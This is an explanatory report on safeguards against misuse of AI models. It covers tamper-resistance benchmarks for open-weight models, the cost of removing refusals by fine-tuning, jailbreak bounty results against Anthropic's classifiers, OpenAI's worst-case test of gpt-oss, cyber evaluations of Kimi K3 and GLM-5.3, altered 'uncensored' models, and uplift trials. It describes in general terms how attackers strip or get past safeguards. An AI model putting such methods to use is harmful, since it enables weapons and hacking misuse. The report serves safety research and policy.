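A developer who tested only the slowest setting could truthfully report that TAR had held for 500 steps, but an attacker can try all five settings. RMU failed in as few as 23 steps here, which suggests the attacks in the gradient-sealing study were too mild to show much, though the two studies used different models.

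### TamperBench

Researchers have mostly tested their defences in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, had up to 8 billion weights, and included five versions of one Llama model with added defences. Two of the nine were harmless fine-tuning, six were harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

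For each combination of model and type of tampering, the team ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. A result counted only if the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. This condition matters because one Qwen model, tampered with as far as possible, looked very harmful but had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, so it would have been little help to someone trying to misuse it.

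Every model ended above 0.74 under its worst attack. The table ranks some of them by that worst score.

| Model | Worst harm score after tampering |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained only | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no added defence | 0.88 |
| The same Llama with CRL, a relative of circuit breaking | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, with post-training | 0.85 |
| The same Llama with TAR | 0.76 |

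TAR's lower score came with a large drop in performance on the knowledge test. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on that test, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama. Part of the drop came from not answering in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

Post-training had no consistent effect. The post-trained Qwen models ended up less harmful than the pretrained-only versions, but the post-trained Llama models ended up more harmful. Hossain and colleagues attribute the Llama result to better answers, since refusal rates were similar. A harm score can therefore rise because a model is more capable, even if it refuses just as often. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as related models with 8 billion.

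The defences did better against weaker tampering. When the team limited training to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a specially tuned defence called Booster cut the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. CRL also reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26. These methods may therefore help somewhat when developers weaken safeguards by accident, or when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its own servers, where it can limit the training and inspect the data.

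A rival benchmark scores the whole course of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, check a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile training and calculate

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

with the length of the run counted as 1. Safety is the share of dangerous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on general tests. Multiplying them means that a model cannot score well by being safe and useless. TAR came last of eleven models on this measure, at 0.145, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 came first, at 0.358.

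Counting the whole run makes sense, since a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that lasts 50. The ranking is less persuasive. Phi-3 has no special defence against tampering, and a model that never knew much dangerous biology will look safe by this formula even if it learns the subject easily. Each test also used only 100 questions, too few for the gap between 0.321 for a Llama model with a defence and 0.316 for a slightly different Llama without one to be meaningful.

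### Steps, examples and dollars

Researchers usually state tamper resistance in training steps, but sometimes in training examples or tokens. A step might use 16 examples in one study and 64 in another, so training on 10,000 examples would take 625 steps in the first and about 160 in the second.

The difference between counting examples and counting steps has already caused confusion. Casper and colleagues wrote that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas the best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look far wider. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps is 9,600 examples, so part of the gap in the original comparison may not exist. The re-tests of TAR still count against its early claim, because that claim was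 made in steps.

Step counts also depend on how a model's weights happen to be arranged. Two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers and yet learn at different speeds. Under idealised assumptions, the number of steps that guarantees an attacker success is roughly

√(2Ld² / ε)

where d is the distance between the released weights and the ones he wants, ε is the error he will put up with, and L measures how sharply the loss curves. Rosati and colleagues found a way to raise L enormously without changing the model's answers, and standard fine-tuning then wrecked the model before it could learn anything harmful. They also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any safeguard of this general type, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They see such methods as protection against accidents and not against a determined attacker.

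This matters for data filtering too, which had seemed the most durable safeguard. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rearranging the weights of an unfiltered model takes little compute and reproduces the resistance to retraining of the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. So the many steps needed to retrain the filtered model may have had little to do with what was missing from its training data. The filtered model still lacks the knowledge, though, so an attacker has to get it from another source.

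What an attacker actually pays can be written as

cost = steps × price per step + data + skilled labour

The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* described filtering as about ten times as tamper-resistant as earlier methods. An increase from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would raise an attacker's cost from $20 to $200, which would probably deter few people who were willing to spend $20 to build a weapon.

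Now suppose assembling the right training data costs $20,000, in line with O'Brien and colleagues' guess of tens of thousands of dollars. The same tenfold gain in steps raises the total cost from $20,020 to $20,200, an increase of less than 1%. Nearly all of the cost comes from the data, which a step count doesn't measure.

The difficulty of getting the data depends on the safeguard. To undo refusal training, an attacker needs only examples of a model complying, which take no expertise to write. Training on harmless text may restore suppressed knowledge, as it did after circuit breaking, so the attacker has to look for dangerous material only if the model never learned that knowledge. Even then, Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for such data would hinder an attacker.

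Lack of skill may be becoming less of a barrier because, according to the forum post, AI agents will increasingly do the engineering for people who can't do it themselves. Resistance to fine-tuning also addresses only part of the problem, since people who run a model themselves may have cheaper ways to change its behaviour than retraining it, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already reports the strength of closed models' safeguards in dollars, and a similar measure for open-weight models would be more informative than the number of training steps.

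The cost of removing a safeguard, whatever it is today, will probably fall. The forum post uses estimates that computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate they fall 74-fold in three years, and a safeguard meant to cost at least $10,000 to remove throughout that time would have to cost about $700,000 to remove now. This probably overstates the decline, because the factor of three describes training a new model from scratch and may not apply to retraining an old one. If only the price of computing falls, the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to remove now, which is still more than a hundred times the $200.

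The post reports finding no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. Larger models might be better protected, because each training step costs more. If the cost of removing a safeguard rose in proportion to the number of weights, a removal that costs $200 at 7 billion weights would cost $20,000 at 700 billion. But larger models also learn more from each example, so an attacker might need fewer steps.

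### From resistance to misuse

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and the concern is about highly motivated people. Making removal slightly harder should matter most for the unknown number of people between these groups, who would try if it took an evening but give up if it took a month.

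Sharing makes a safeguard's effect even harder to predict. Suppose 200 people have the skill and motive to strip the safeguards from a model, and a better safeguard cuts each person's chance of doing so from 20% to 2%. The expected number who succeed falls from 40 to 4, which reduces this misuse by 90% if they all keep their copies to themselves. But the chance that at least one person succeeds is still 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If that person shares a copy, everybody else can use it, and the better safeguard could prevent almost none of the misuse.

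Tamper resistance also becomes less valuable when a rival model catches up, because people can misuse that model instead. The forum post points out that nobody would spend more on removing a safeguard than on training an equivalent model from scratch, and that spending limit may be much lower if another open-weight model is nearly as good and easier to alter.

No published study appears to have measured how greater tamper resistance affects actual misuse. The studies described here measure what happens when skilled researchers tamper with a model. A more useful test might resemble the ratings given to safes, which Qi and colleagues mention as an example of a carefully limited claim. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. To learn at least whom the safeguard stops, researchers could recruit people of varying skill, give some of them a protected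 model and others the same model without the protection, and record how many restored a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability within a week and how much they spent.

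## Publishing the weights or keeping them on the developer's servers

Tamper resistance matters most to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because publishing them immediately removes most of the developer's other means of control.

### What publication changes

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests and answers, notice patterns of abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues point out two less-discussed losses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who have built on it adopt it. A company can also mark the text or images from its service as AI-made, but someone with the weights can leave the mark out, which makes fakes harder to recognise and trace.

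The developer can still attach a licence to published weights, but has few ways to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use, which Meta's licence forbade.

Publishing the weights also helps people who want to prevent harm. Most of the tampering experiments described so far required weights that outsiders could download. Defenders can also run an open-weight model on their own equipment when they search for flaws or respond to a break-in, which matters if, for example, a hospital isn't allowed to send its records to another company.

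Defenders can also benefit from a closed model if its developer gives them access. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can build working attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Publishing the weights would have given the model to every attacker as well as every defender.

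Some developers seek some of both advantages by releasing a model in stages. In August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners could use the model while the company strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is a short head start for defenders compared with the roughly five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its warning that comparable models had reached the public.

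### What a filter on the server adds

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of the filters it uses with its closed models. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used two extra models, one to check each request and one to check the answer as the main model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow, so it could change the rules and retrain the filters when a new threat appeared.

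Testers found ways past this system. The first filter missed some harmful requests and the second missed some harmful answers, although a reader who saw both together would have recognized the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer alongside the request. To save money, it runs every exchange through an initial check that needs very little computation, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a more careful filter. The initial check uses the main model's internal activity, which the server has to compute anyway.

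Anthropic offered testers rewards for finding a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk weakness if it made the model answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The table compares the successive versions.

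| Version | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a careful one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version refused one real request in 2,000. In about 1,700 hours of work, testers found one high-risk weakness in it and no method that got all eight answers at the required level of detail. It clearly improved on cost, but whether it is stronger is less certain. At the oldest version's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the reward scheme also defeated the third version completely, though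 they needed automated tools and much effort.

Even an attacker who gets past the filters may be left with a much weaker model if he has to disguise everything he asks. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two disguises of the kind that had fooled the older filters, it scored 32.3% and 49%.

These figures come from the company that sells the filtered service, and they cover only weapons of mass destruction, so the same filters would not stop someone from writing scam letters to pensioners. Still, the figures suggest that a hosted model's protection against the most serious misuse comes largely from safeguards outside the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the protection of the whole system depends more on the strength of its filters than on which model it uses.

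A filter checks one exchange at a time, whereas monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges and can lead the company to close an account. The effect of monitoring is harder to measure, because a company can count the accounts it closes but not the misusers it fails to notice. Monitoring also lets a company learn from its failures. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who used its Claude models for hacking, which it would have had little way to detect if the models had run on the hackers' own machines.

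### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of how an altered version would behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing and could collect specialised data, but could not train an equally good model from scratch.

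Researchers trained a model by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its ability on general tests, including GPQA. Disguising a harmful request to get it past a hosted model's refusals makes the model perform worse, but someone with the weights can avoid that loss by training the refusals away.

The team then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialised data, and another for hacking. The biology version improved a great deal. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused every question, while the biology version scored above the experts' level of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

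OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each of these puzzles to solve three quarters of them. In the simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's closed model o3 made any progress without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests.

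To decide whether to publish, OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, which it had already judged to be below the level it calls "High". A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might slightly increase the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

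The comparison could err in either direction. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably overestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. But a real attacker might have better data and tools than OpenAI used.

For the comparison with closed models on biology, OpenAI tested a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what a misuser might get by tricking the public version. If the public version's safeguards work well, a misuser gets less than that, and comparing test scores understates how much publishing an equally capable model would add to their options.

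The study also offers a little evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had cut some of the biological material in the model's pretraining data by about half. It made no such cut for its closed model o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well in biology after similar training to remove refusals. Halving the material had no visible effect here, but it is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, which *Deep Ignorance* tried to do.

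Wallace and colleagues shared the worry that risk can build up over a series of releases. They expected that small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level, and thought developers would then need new methods to keep publishing weights safely.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated break-in

Open-weight models improved quickly over the following year. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far the model got through a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

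| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 attempts |

According to TechInformed's account of the test, the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge, so step 17 is probably less than halfway through the work. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 separate tasks, while the leading closed models succeeded in about half of them.

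The simulation was easier than a real attack. The evaluators gave the model initial access to the network and deliberately left a route through it. Nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators switched off the safeguards around the American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The gap between 17 and 28.5 is therefore a gap in ability. A criminal can use all of Kimi K3's abilities, but he can use all of a closed model's abilities only if he can defeat its filters and avoid losing his account. If he can't, Kimi K3 may be more useful to him even though it is weaker.

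Other open-weight models have since come closer to the best closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June in some of AISI's tests.

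Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but the two governments found much the same weakness in Kimi K3.

OpenAI could defend publishing gpt-oss by showing that even its most dangerous version was less capable than a closed model it considered tolerable. A developer whose model approaches the best closed ones in hacking can't make that argument and has to rely on others, such as the benefit to defenders or the existence of similar open-weight models.

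### Counting altered copies

Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models whose creators advertise that they no longer refuse. The counts differ considerably:

- In November 2025, Stephen Casper of MIT found about 7,000 by searching for two common labels, as he said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.
- In May 2026, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, counted over 6,000 under just one of those labels, up from about 600 in 2024.
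- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the publication Transformer, put the figure for July 2026 at more than 6,500 under three labels.
- *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 entries that describe models with altered safeguards.

The first three counts of altered models fall and then rise in date order, probably because the counters searched for different words. NPR's comparison over time uses a single label, so the tenfold growth it found is better evidence of a real change, though some of that growth may come from more people using the label. One person may also post the same model in several sizes or file formats, so the number of entries is not the number of distinct models.

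The labels don't guarantee much either. The creator of one altered version of GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Other altered versions may have become less capable as well as less likely to refuse, as happened to some of the models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with.

The counts show that people who want to misuse a model seldom have to alter it themselves, though doing so has become easy. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altering a model once took a senior specialist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. That can only be true of small models, not of one the size of Kimi K3. The altered models that most people can run at home are therefore much less capable than the ones that worry governments.

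Hugging Face could make altered copies harder to find. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for attacks. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still on the site. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime, so the company has to judge by creators' descriptions of their models, and creators can word those more discreetly.

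### What downloads reveal about use

Download figures measure misuse even less directly than counts of models do. A program may fetch the same file every time it starts, which makes one user look like hundreds. One download may also end up on a server that thousands of people use. Neither downloads nor model counts measure what people asked a model to do, and the developer can't find out, because the model runs on other people's machines and doesn't need an internet connection.

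Many of those people have lawful reasons. NPR mentions security researchers, and police who might simulate a terrorist attack. It also found users on the social network X who said they had made pornography, and someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a criminal forum, it found a member recommending a tool for removing refusals to somebody planning scam calls. These cases show that some would-be misusers know about altered models, but they don't show how many do or how much the models helped them.

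The evidence is better for fake sexual images because it covers what offenders do. Casper reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images online, has found over several years that offenders prefer open-weight image models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of anyone moderating or detecting what they make. Transformer reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians.

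### Does openness outweigh the other choices?

Casper thinks making open-weight models safer is probably the most important use for research on safeguards, since people can remove the safeguards these models come with. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks with little supervision, and he thinks running the models privately makes this far more dangerous. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that there is less point in restricting closed models once open-weight ones can do similar things.

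Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals from AI models, disputes that publication is mainly a danger. He compares the models to search engines, which criminals also use, and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He told NPR that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". Casper accepts part of this argument, saying it is hard to overstate how much good open-weight models do by spreading influence and making safety research possible.

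Another argument against the pessimists is that the predicted harm hasn't appeared. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, wrote on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. After a wave of announcements of critical software flaws later that month, Lambert wrote a post called *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the risks from AI hacking had begun to materialise with that wave, but he also saw signs that defenders were putting more people and money into repairs.

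The quiet month and the wave of flaws are both weak evidence about open-weight models. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine leaves no record with Z.ai, so investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. Özcan and colleagues likewise warn against taking the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The reported flaws aren't attacks, and people may have found them with closed models. Lambert's observation still deserves some weight, because an enormous increase in attacks would have been hard to miss whichever models the attackers used.

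Closed models are also misused. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make fake child abuse images, despite the safeguards. Such cases are easier to discover when a company keeps records of what its users ask, so counting known cases tends to make closed models look worse than open ones.

The claim that openness matters most seems right for a single model, because the decision to publish its weights determines whether most of its other safeguards can keep working. The claim is weaker for total misuse across all models. The first open-weight model to reach a given level of ability makes a large difference to people who want to avoid being watched, but the fifth may make hardly any, because they already have four to choose from. The marginal risk of publishing can therefore be large for one developer and very small for another.

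### Safeguards that depend on each other

The value of refusal training depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights. Suppose that without refusal training a model complies with a share *c*₀ of harmful requests, and with it a smaller share *c*₁. Suppose also that a share *s* of malicious attempts goes to an altered copy, which complies as often as if the developer had never trained it to refuse. Refusal training then prevents a share

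(1 − *s*) × (*c*₀ − *c*₁)

of attempts. For a closed model whose weights have stayed secret, *s* is zero and the training has its full effect. If everybody uses altered copies, *s* is one and the training prevents nothing.

An invented example shows how this affects the developer's decision. In it, people make 1,000 malicious attempts, and refusal training cuts the model's compliance from 90% to 10%. A filter on the developer's server would stop 70% of the harmful answers the model gives. If the developer publishes the weights, 80% of the attempts go to altered copies. For now, the example leaves out attempts that move to other companies' models.

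| Release | Successes without refusal training | Successes with refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 900 | 740 |
| Closed model, no filter | 900 | 100 |
| Closed model with a filter | 270 | 30 |

The baseline is a published model without refusal training, with which 900 misuse attempts succeed. Adding refusal training alone prevents 160 of them. Keeping the weights private alone prevents none, because the model still complies and there is no filter. Doing both prevents 800. Most of that benefit comes from the combination, so there is no single correct way to divide the 800 between the two choices.

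Refusal training and filters stop many of the same requests. On a closed model with neither, adding the filter alone would prevent 630 successes and adding refusal training alone would prevent 800, but adding both would prevent only 870. The overlap could be larger in practice if the requests that get past refusal training also get past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute check and their more thorough filter made somewhat different mistakes, which is why using both worked better than using either alone.

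Nobody knows the real value of *s*, and it surely varies with the kind of misuse. If only 20% of attempts went to altered copies, the published model with refusal training would allow 260 successes instead of 740. Many people also use open-weight models through an app or a business that runs the original version, with its refusal training intact and perhaps a filter added. Refusal training is therefore still worth doing before publication, though mainly for its effect on people who would not look for an altered copy.

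The effectiveness of data filtering depends less on whether the weights are published, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge either way. After publication, however, nobody monitors prompts for dangerous papers. Publication makes tamper resistance more valuable and refusal training less valuable.

Publishing a model's weights also reduces how much misuse other developers prevent by training their models to refuse. In the earlier example of displacement, stricter training at one company cut successful attempts from 580 to 370, a drop of 210. The other model in that example complied 60% of the time. If it were instead an altered open-weight model that always complied, the same training would cut successful attempts only from 700 to 550, a drop of 150.

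This applies only to tasks that the open-weight model can do as well as the closed one. When a task needs the newest closed models, people they refuse have no equally capable alternative, so refusals and filters keep their full effect until an open-weight model catches up. For hacking, AISI estimates this delay at four to seven months, which gives defenders time to find and repair the flaws.

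## Controlled trials of whether AI help makes people more capable of harm

Filtering, refusals and control of the weights affect what help people can get from a model, but they affect misuse only if that help lets people do something they could not otherwise have done. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Researchers investigate this with uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with similar people who don't.

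### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the misusers they worry about, usually novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that mostly required participants to have taken at least one college course in a relevant science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it.

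The researchers then assign people at random to one of two groups. Both groups can search the internet, and one also gets an AI model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. Keeping AI away from the control group now takes some effort, because search engines put AI answers above their results.

Researchers cannot ask participants to build a weapon, so they use a substitute task, such as harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, a set of difficult questions, or a written plan that nobody will carry out. Experts score the plans without knowing which participants had access to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends also testing the model alone, which shows whether people added anything or just passed on its answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*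 (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it implies that a model helps, and the evidence does not always show an improvement.

A trial also needs enough people to detect the effect it is looking for. If the success rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to distinguish success rates of 20% and 40%. It needs about 430 in each group to distinguish 5% from 10%, which is also a doubling. Trials of very hard tasks, where few people succeed, therefore have to be large to detect effects that matter.

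### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

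The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either reducing the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

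The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

Other measures suggest a moderate effect. People with AI succeeded more often at keeping cells alive (68.8% against 55.3%), and about six days sooner. The team tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and the share of people who reached a step was higher with AI for 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after low success rates weakened the original one, so it deserves less weight than a planned result.

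Some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA pieces, but many had requested several and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of the group succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Choosing the pieces required no manual skill, and a better model could have helped many more people choose correctly.

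### Novices at a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found a much larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet search alone. The other 47, who could program, each typically did one longer task using one or the other.

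Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI scored higher than experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took.

| Trial and task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
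| Active Site: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Active Site: keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio: virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio: questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio: long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The effect on the question sets is large, but it comes from only ten people, so another ten might have benefited considerably more or less. But AI made no difference on the long design task. The researchers suspect this is because they gave participants the key scientific paper for it. If so, the result gives some support, for models of that generation, to O'Brien's original argument that a model adds little for someone who already has the right document. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain.

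### Trials by developers

The Amazon trial is larger than either of these, with 527 novices, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group wrote an attack plan with the model, another wrote one without it, and a third wrote one without it and then revised the plan using the model. Gupta and colleagues counted the model as giving material uplift only if it significantly improved both new and revised plans, by at least a tenth of the scoring range. The model met this test only for radiological plans.

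Experts also rated the model's instruction as expert level or better for 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, yet neither subject showed material uplift. A model can evidently explain things as well as an expert without making a novice's plan much better. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect the experts' opinion of what would have worked.

Anthropic's trials have been much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one from 2025, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of this kind found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.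 The Future of Life Institute found no comparable trial at the six other developers it reviewed.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two more trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. One trial measured the number of critical failures in written virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those with the older Opus 4.5. A control group with only the internet averaged 11.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The models clearly seem to have helped, but the older Opus did better than its successor, so a difference of one failure between versions probably means little.

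### Why the results differ

The tasks are a likely reason that the Active Site and Scale AI results differ. The models can't be the main reason, because both trials used models from about the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. A novice can copy a model's answer into a form, but in the laboratory has to look at a dish of cells and judge whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Requiring three successes in a row also means that bad advice on one task can cancel good advice on the other two.

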